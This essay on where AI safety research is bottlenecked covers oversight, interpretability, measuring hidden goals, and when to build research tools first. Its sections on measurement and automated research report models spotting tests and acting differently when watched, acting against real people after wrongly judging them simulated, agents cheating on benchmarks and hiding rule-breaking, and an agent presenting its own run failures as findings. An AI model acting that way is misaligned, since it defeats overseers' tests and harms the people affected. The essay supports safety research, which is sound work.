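Scalable oversight has bottlenecks of its own. Some errors might be acceptable in marking essays, but a single error could be disastrous in running a laboratory. Someone would also have to limit the harm from the errors that remain, which is a problem in robustness. Guarantees for scalable oversight may also hold only if training has come close enough to its end point, and it is not clear how to check that.

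The case for it has strengthened as AI systems have taken over more research. Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can work as automated alignment researchers by having them train models to avoid ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. It chose this task partly because public benchmarks already measure many of these failures. Problems that can be measured this way are the most likely to be solved soon without a funder's help, because anyone can have agents work on them and score the results.

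A theory of agents or a new approach to interpretability has no benchmark that gives it a clear score. If AI systems produce most of the proposals, people will have to tell the good ones from those that merely look good. Scalable oversight would then be a bottleneck for almost every safety problem without a clear score. It isn't strictly required, because people can still do this research themselves, but they might be much slower.

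Companies will presumably do some of this work anyway, because they want to sell systems for difficult jobs. They have less reason to prepare for a model that is trying to deceive its overseers, at least until such a model costs them money, so a safety funder would add more by supporting that preparation.

### Reading what a model computes

The argument for interpretability as the bottleneck is that behavioural tests become less informative as models improve. A more capable model can be better at acting well during a test, but it isn't clear that it would be any better at keeping signs of the test out of its internal activity. Reading that activity might therefore keep working after behavioural tests have failed.

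Sceptics reply that a capable model with bad goals would benefit from being hard to read. If developers found a bad plan inside a model and retrained it until the plan no longer showed up, they might only have selected a model whose plans their tools can't detect. Soares adds that a tool built to read a model's present concepts could fail just when the model develops new ones. These objections suggest that the important problem is building tools that keep working as the model changes, though they don't show that interpretability can't work. A tool's success on today's models may reveal little about whether it will keep working after such changes.

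Some dependencies between problems are already visible, such as the direct link from interpretability to measurement. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues found that changing a model's internal activity could make it act less as if it were being tested. This requires much less than a full account of the model, because researchers need to find only one kind of information.

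Calling "interpretability" the bottleneck is therefore too broad to guide a grant. Researchers once confidently identified superposition as the obstacle and put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders to deal with it, but later disagreed about how much superposition there was. Many researchers and several companies also work on interpretability already, so another general project might speed up results only slightly. A better choice would be a tool that another group of researchers is waiting for.

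### Measuring hidden goals

If a model can detect when someone is testing it, passing a test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this problem. A model that behaves well everywhere can give the same test results as one that behaves well only when it detects cues correlated with testing, such as the style of the prompts. No finite set of tests containing those cues can distinguish the two models.

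In practice, a model may recognise only some tests. Consider a tester who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal. With such a goal, it misbehaves in half of the tests it fails to recognise and in none of the others. Without one, it always passes. The tester runs ten independent tests, and the model passes them all:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of passing all ten with a hidden goal | Chance of a hidden goal after passing |
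|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 19% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

When the recognition rate is 99%, the tester learns almost nothing from ten clean results. Lowering that rate to 90% would help more than running another ten tests, which would reduce the final figure only to about 18%.

Real models appear to be good at distinguishing tests from real use. AISI found that every model in one set of its evaluations could do so reliably when asked. There is also evidence that models do this without being asked. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models often mentioned the test in their reasoning, and misbehaved more when the researchers removed this awareness. Apollo had also concluded that its tests of one Claude model were unreliable because of such awareness.

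Bad results can also be misleading. According to the paper on sycophancy, models sometimes act misaligned because researchers seem to expect it. If so, an evaluator might not be able to trust either a pass or a failure.

An incident in 2026 gives some reason to take failures seriously anyway. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in July, models undergoing its cybersecurity tests acted against real people unconnected to the tests, though no real-world harm resulted. The most serious case involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that the people were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing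 so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe nothing is real. This seems right, because the people in the original incident were real, and the model's belief that they weren't did not protect them.

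Newer models behaved better, but nobody has established why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Such a disagreement between two well-informed organisations is good evidence that poor measurement is holding back other safety work. Researchers can invent new training methods, but they can't confirm which ones remove a hidden goal and which only teach a model to conceal it. Smith and colleagues found a similar difficulty in research on deception detectors.

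Partial substitutes include OpenAI's tests that resemble real use, AISI's more realistic test environments, and attempts to suppress a model's awareness of being tested directly. These help for now, but models are also getting better at spotting tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at detecting when it was being tested, and that the later Mythos Preview seemed to show more awareness than Opus 4.6. A company preparing to release a model may also be reluctant to pay for a test that could delay it. For both reasons, outside funding could speed up better measurement more than it would speed up most work on rewards.

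### Access, computing power, people and adoption

A method for finding hidden goals is of little use to someone who can't access the model they want to test. After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its records for others. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Outsiders would have needed Anthropic's permission to do this, however good their methods were. They can study models with downloadable weights, but these may differ from the strongest private models in important ways.

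The four incidents also happened because someone had misconfigured the system, which Claude had been told was a simulation without internet access. Preventing that mistake didn't require solving any open problem in alignment. Sometimes organisations need to use precautions they already know about, as the 2026 Singapore Consensus found for AI-generated sexual abuse images. A lack of adoption fails the first test for a research bottleneck because it doesn't prevent researchers from solving problems, but it can keep their solutions from doing any good.

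Computing power is another possible limit. *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, by Brown, presents Stephen McAleer's view that alignment needs techniques that scale with the computing power used for reinforcement learning. McAleer's candidates include scalable oversight, adversarial training (exposing a model to inputs designed to make it fail) and models with planted flaws. Brown disagreed with parts of the talk. If McAleer is right, a university group could have the best idea in the field but be unable to test it. A funder would then do more good by buying computing time than by supporting another theorist. Developing a theory of agents, by contrast, needs very little computing power at first.

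Wentworth thinks the bottleneck is a shortage of skilled people. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he says progress on the core problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and that the field has recruited too many ordinary science undergraduates through effective altruism clubs. He has tried training people and doubts anything can replace years of technical study. His evidence is mostly his own experience, including a theory conference where many participants seemed to be making progress. The participants had already chosen to work on these problems, so the conference can't show how physicists in general would do.

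Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, was more hopeful about newcomers. He thought a talented and dedicated generalist with no background in AI could, within a year, become one of the 25 people with the broadest knowledge of alignment. The two claims can both be true, since understanding many approaches is different from solving a problem that none of them has solved. Karnofsky wanted people who would work on understanding the approaches, and estimated that fewer than 20 people were doing such strategic research full time at any organisation.

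Karnofsky also doubted that money was the main constraint, because funders did not know what to spend it on. The Alignment Project has since turned down more than nine out of ten applications. That rejection rate would show a shortage of money only if many of the rejected projects were good. The reviewers' ratings of the best proposals they could not fund would help determine whether they were.

### Different pictures of the danger

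Karnofsky's own candidate was the question of how hard alignment is. With good arguments that it is very hard, funders could concentrate on persuading governments and companies to coordinate, and with good arguments that it is not, they could help the most careful developers move faster. These strategies work against each other, so a wrong guess could do harm as well as waste money.

One researcher proposed measuring the difficulty of alignment as a ratio of two estimates. The first is how many years people would need to build aligned AI of human-level generality if they waited until they were more than 95% confident it was safe. The second is how many years it will take to build AI of that level as things stand. By this researcher's reading, many AI scientists implied a ratio of about 1, leading companies implied about 1.1 to 1.5, and many people at Soares's institute thought 2 or more was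 quite possible. If AI of that level would take ten years as things stand, these ratios mean no delay, one to five extra years, and ten or more extra years.

Safety research can continue without an answer, so this is more a bottleneck for decisions than for research. Researchers may also find an answer by solving the easier problems and seeing how quickly they advance to harder ones. A critic of that approach noted that it works only if difficulty rises smoothly. If one missing piece blocks everything beyond a certain point, researchers could make steady progress up to that point without any warning.

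Much of the disagreement over bottlenecks comes from this uncertainty. In an invented example, a grant for a theory of agents does 10 units of good if AI systems become powerful abruptly and 1 if they improve gradually. A grant for measurement does 1 unit in the abrupt case and 4 in the gradual one. If q is the chance of the abrupt case, then

value of theory = 10q + 1 × (1 − q)

value of measurement = 1 × q + 4 × (1 − q)

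Measurement and theory are equal when q is 25%. Measurement is ahead by 3.4 to 2.8 at Ngo's figure of about 20%, while theory is ahead by 5.5 to 2.5 if q is 50%. Two people could therefore agree about every arrow in a dependency graph and still rank the problems differently because they disagree about q.

The example also shows the value of answering Karnofsky's question. A funder who could find out in advance which case would occur would choose theory in one and measurement in the other. If q is 20%, this would raise the expected result from 3.4 units to 5.2. Even a partial answer could be worth more than a better estimate of how much measurement helps oversight.

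Citation data can't show whether AI progress will be gradual or abrupt. Researchers who expect gradual progress write and cite papers about existing models, so a map of citations mainly shows which expectation is more common. If progress is abrupt, the work that turns out to be needed may have hardly any citations yet, or not exist.

Experiments could help a little. Karnofsky suggested working out which results would change informed people's views of the difficulty, running those experiments where possible, and paying for forecasts of the rest. One reader asked Soares whether he would change his mind if models' ability to learn from their prompts turned out to improve smoothly with size. It would take very little effort to get both sides to answer such questions in writing before anyone runs the experiments.

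## When is direct work a better choice than enabling work?

Direct work is the better choice when too little time is left for a new tool or method to be worth the effort of making it. Time runs out when more safety research would no longer help, perhaps because somebody has released an AI system too powerful to correct. Nobody knows when that will be, and AI systems that do research may be bringing it closer. These systems are also changing which jobs are worth a person's time, because so far they are much better at improving a score than at choosing what the score should measure.

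### How much time enabling work needs

Suppose a team has T years left. If it does direct work throughout, it produces T years' worth of results. If it spends the first L years building a tool that multiplies its pace by s, it produces nothing while it builds and s(T − L) afterwards. The tool pays off if s(T − L) is greater than T, which is the same as

T > sL / (s − 1)

If a tool takes two years to build and makes research 1.5 times as fast, building it first yields more research than direct work only after six years, including the two spent building. If the tool makes research three times as fast, it does so after three years.

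| Speed-up from the tool | Break-even time if it takes 6 months to build | If it takes 2 years | If it takes 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5.5 years | 22 years | 99 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 years | 6 years | 27 years |
| 2 times | 1 year | 4 years | 18 years |
| 3 times | 9 months | 3 years | 13.5 years |

Project Hindsight found a lag of roughly nine years for basic research on an assigned problem. With that lag, even a method that tripled the pace of safety research would take more than 13 years to match the progress from direct work.

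The formula leaves out the possibility that the tool fails. If the tool works with probability p, and the team returns to its old pace if it doesn't, the expected speed-up is 1 + p(s − 1). A tool with an even chance of tripling the pace therefore has the same expected speed-up as one that is certain to double it, and its break-even time rises from three years to four. With a one-in-four chance, it rises to six.

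Slow adoption also delays the break-even point. If researchers take another three years to start using a finished tool, and work at their old pace in the meantime, the break-even point comes three years later.

If someone else would have built the tool anyway, the team gains only from having it earlier, so the same calculation applies only to the time until the rival version would have appeared. A two-year project that triples the pace is a waste if an equally good tool would have appeared within three years, even if there are 20 years left. This matters more now that an AI system may be able to build the rival tool.

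### How AI changes the sum

The most detailed public evidence on how fast AI is speeding up research comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

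Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public part also depends on the choice of data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

Suppose five years were left at the old pace, and doubling that pace cuts this to two and a half. A two-year project that triples the pace of safety research takes three years to break even, so it goes from a good choice to a bad one. But if AI also halves the time needed to build the tool, the project breaks even in a year and a half and is worthwhile again. So the effect of AI depends on whether it speeds up a particular enabling project as much as it shortens the time left.

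AI won't speed up every project equally. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then under a simple economic model total output rose by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, and the increase could be smaller than the model implies because AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. He also quotes Anthropic's statement from April that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment."

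Experiments also need computing power, which AI labour does not supply. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require better algorithms to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast, because part of that progress comes from simply training on more computing power. Finding those algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. Kwa, using different assumptions, gets 3.5 times. On either estimate, most of the gain in labour is lost to waiting for experiments.

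This limit doesn't apply to some safety research. Theorists need little computing power, and many experiments on small models run in under an hour. If AI can do this kind of work well, the pace of research could rise nearly as much as the amount of labour.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI agents already do well at finding training methods that reduce well-understood alignment failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's automated researchers, which ran on Claude, worked on ten kinds of failure. For each kind, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, but not on one further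 benchmark. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method improved the score on that hidden benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding training hardware, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

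The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues point out. The researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. Even so, if a benchmark exists and attempts are cheap, paying people to devise better training methods is probably poor value for a funder.

More surprisingly, starting Chen's agents from a human idea did not help them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) seems to contradict this, finding that people still play a pivotal part in AI-run research, particularly in coming up with ideas. But its agents were creating benchmarks, whereas Chen's were improving scores on benchmarks that people had already chosen and checked. Both results make sense if human judgement matters most in deciding what to measure.

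Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, makes much the same distinction. He expects AI agents to take over designing and running experiments fairly soon, but he groups benchmark design with conceptual research, which depends on judgement about what alignment means. He adds that designing the measure is often the hardest part of an experiment.

Tests on ordinary research work show a similar gap. Epoch AI, a research group, gave leading models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A month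 later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The gap may not last long, since Epoch had already dropped one charting task from the test because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

### Judging the results

When agents greatly increase research output, checking it can become the bottleneck. Suppose a field produces 40 results a year and its reviewers can check 50. If agents raise production to 400, the field gets 50 checked results, 25% more than before. Adding more agents would not raise that number, but doubling the reviewers' capacity would double it.

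Reviewing work less carefully to save time is a bad idea in alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong case for a model's safety even if they are not trying to deceive anyone. Many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success, and people judge them wrongly in consistent ways. If developers train agents on human approval, the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Later experiments usually expose such errors in physics, but alignment researchers might discover one only after a dangerous model is released.

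Errors can also share a cause. If three independent tests each have a 20% chance of missing a hidden goal, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If they all rely on the same false assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues think AI research will have more of these shared errors than human research, because copies of one model have the same training and the same blind spots. If so, more evidence from AI research would add less than it seems to.

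This argument is a warning rather than a measurement, but some evidence supports parts of it. In the experiment at Anthropic, monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others had concealed that they were breaking the rules. That rate is low, and the monitors had clear rules to enforce. *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that current agents did not do well enough on a test of locating such cheating, which casts doubt on their ability to review each other.

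*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that even models' ability to do AI research is becoming difficult to assess.

AI agents will probably soon supply ordinary research software and new training methods for well-measured failures, so a two-year human project on either could easily fail the break-even test. The case for working on better ways to check research is stronger, because they help with everything the agents produce and agents are less likely to supply them unaided.

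### Capability spillover

A safety result may also make AI systems more powerful, which would shorten the time left before dangerous systems arrive. In the break-even formula, a year lost this way counts the same as a year spent building. If a two-year project makes safety research 1.5 times as fast but brings dangerous systems six months closer, its break-even time rises from six years to seven and a half.

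According to the alignment researcher who drew a technology tree as a toy game, a result's effect depends on what it makes possible next and who is waiting to use it. Researchers often try to estimate spillover by asking how much a result helps safety compared with capabilities, which this researcher considers too simple. A researcher should therefore ask who else would want the result and what they could use it for besides safety work. A result that makes existing products 5% better is less worrying than one that allows a new kind of system.

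Enabling work is probably more likely than direct work to spill over into unintended uses, because its value comes from being useful for many things. If someone improves robustness as one step in a safety plan, others can take the improvement and ignore the rest of the plan. A complete method for making a model follow people's intentions is harder to misuse. Companies want such a method too, but mostly for its intended purpose.

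Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the most debated case. Critics say that it made chatbots commercially valuable, which drew money into building stronger models. Some add that it made the remaining problems worse, because a model trained on approval can look well behaved without being so. Paul Christiano has argued that harder problems depend on easier ones, since researchers could hardly learn to supervise systems beyond human ability without first learning to align the models they had.

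The dispute depends partly on how soon companies would have developed the method anyway. If they would have done so soon, the work did little harm, as defenders sometimes say, but it also did little good, since safety researchers would have had the method soon too. The exception is any effect that depends on who developed the method first. Christiano's group worked on it for alignment before it had obvious commercial value, which may have shaped how people used and studied it. Nobody has measured that influence, and the dispute remains unsettled.

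It is easier to test a related question, whether scores on safety benchmarks simply rise as models become more capable. In 2024 Richard Ren and co-authors combined each model's results on common ability tests into a single capability score, then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it across many models. Scores on many of the benchmarks followed it closely, including those on a popular test of truthfulness. On some others, such as tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models did worse. Ren and co-authors warned that companies could present ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

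This is useful evidence about what would happen without a safety funder. If a score rises whenever models improve, companies will probably raise it anyway. It is weaker evidence about spillover from safety work to capabilities. However strong or weak the correlation, it doesn't show whether work aimed at truthfulness also makes models more capable. To find out, someone would have to test a model's abilities before and after applying a safety method. Chen and colleagues did this only partly. They rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's abilities, but did not reject methods for increasing them.

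A problem that eases as models become more capable can still deserve funding if the improvement might come too late. The correlation between capability and truthfulness across models does not show whether developers will make models acceptably truthful before those models become dangerously capable.

### Visible and obscure problems

Direct work on safety could also do harm without making any model more powerful. One researcher has argued that company leaders and governments are unlikely to release a system that they can see has serious unsolved problems. Solving those visible problems would bring the release forward and leave less time to work on problems that leaders have overlooked or do not understand. On this argument, solving a visible problem may have little value or even do harm, and making an obscure problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

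Whether solving a visible problem is worthwhile depends on whether company leaders would delay releasing a system until the problem was solved. Suppose that solving it does 4 units of good if the company was going to release the system anyway, and 6 units of harm if the company would otherwise have held back. The work is then worth doing only if the chance of the company holding back is below 40%.

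Direct work may often be the better choice. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok publicly called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later, despite such a visible fault, the Pentagon announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Competition may push companies to release systems with known dangers, and in that case fixing those dangers does straightforward good. Other critics distrust the argument against fixing visible problems because it would count against almost any improvement to which people might respond badly. Christiano's reply about human feedback also applies, since researchers may be unable to solve some obscure problems until they have solved visible ones.

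The argument supports revealing problems more strongly than it supports leaving them unsolved. Revealing a problem helps if leaders respond by waiting, and it helps other researchers even if leaders don't wait. This strengthens the case for measuring hidden goals, which would support other safety work and show decision-makers something they can't see now. A convincing demonstration might also lengthen the time left, which very little other research can do.

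### Crowding and mixed portfolios

So far the break-even formula has treated a team as choosing one kind of work for everybody. A field can let a few people build a tool while the rest carry on. If a share f of its researchers builds the tool and everyone then uses it, the condition becomes

T > L + fL / (s − 1)

If a tool takes two years to build and speeds up research by 1.5 times, the break-even time drops from 6 years to 2.2 when only 5% of researchers have to build it. If the tool speeds up research by only 10%, the break-even time drops from 22 years to 3. Modest tools with many users are therefore much better investments than they appear under the original formula. But however the work is divided, a tool can't help if the time left is shorter than the time it takes to build.

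The next table shows the years' worth of results that a field would produce with the 1.5-times tool, assuming that 5% of its researchers could build it as quickly as everyone could:

| Who builds the tool | If 3 years are left | If 15 years are left | Average, if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| 5% of researchers | 3.4 | 21.4 | 12.4 |
| Everyone | 1.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 |

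If everyone builds, the field does badly in the short case, when doing badly is most harmful. A small team of builders does best in both cases. That advantage depends on the others using the tool, so there is good reason to involve them before anyone starts building.

Crowding is another reason to do both kinds of work. The tenth team on a problem usually adds less than the first, because the others have already tried the promising ideas. Suppose that progress on each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, and that enabling work is 1.5 times as valuable as direct work when equal numbers of people do each. The best split of 100 people is then about 69 on enabling work and 31 on direct work, which produces about 20% more value than putting all 100 on enabling work.

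A count of researchers can make a problem look more crowded than it is. The researcher who made the technology tree found only about 50 papers on robustness at a major machine-learning conference in 2022. Most were about current products, and the researcher guessed that the effective competition on robustness for very powerful systems was about ten papers. Cheap AI agents now change this calculation for any problem with a good benchmark, because a new human team may be competing with thousands of automated attempts.

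It makes sense for the field to fund both direct and enabling work, but each funder doesn't need to split its money the same way. If nine-tenths of the field's money already goes to direct work, a small funder might reasonably put everything into enabling work. The funder would need to know what others support and adjust when that changes.

The right mix also depends on forecasts of the time left, which have changed a lot recently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation of METR's estimate predicts superintelligence within a year. If that were right, a tool that took three months to build would have to speed up its builders' work by more than a third to be worth building, and a tool that took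 over a year would be useless.

Long forecasts also have problems. In the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* (about 2017), Cotton-Barratt warned that work for distant scenarios might turn out to be "completely confused", because people could not yet picture the systems involved. The article suggested concentrating on essentials such as transparency if five years were left, and allowing more theory if there were thirty. It also raised the concern that research on neural networks might be wasted if powerful AI came from something else. Nearly ten years later the leading systems are still neural networks, so that research is still relevant, though few people could have been sure then that it would be.

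Funders can rely less on any one forecast by paying for enabling projects in stages. A two-year project that delivers a rough but usable version after six months will have done some good even if the time left turns out to be short. Before paying for the next stage, the funder can compare it with direct work again, taking into account what agents can do by then.
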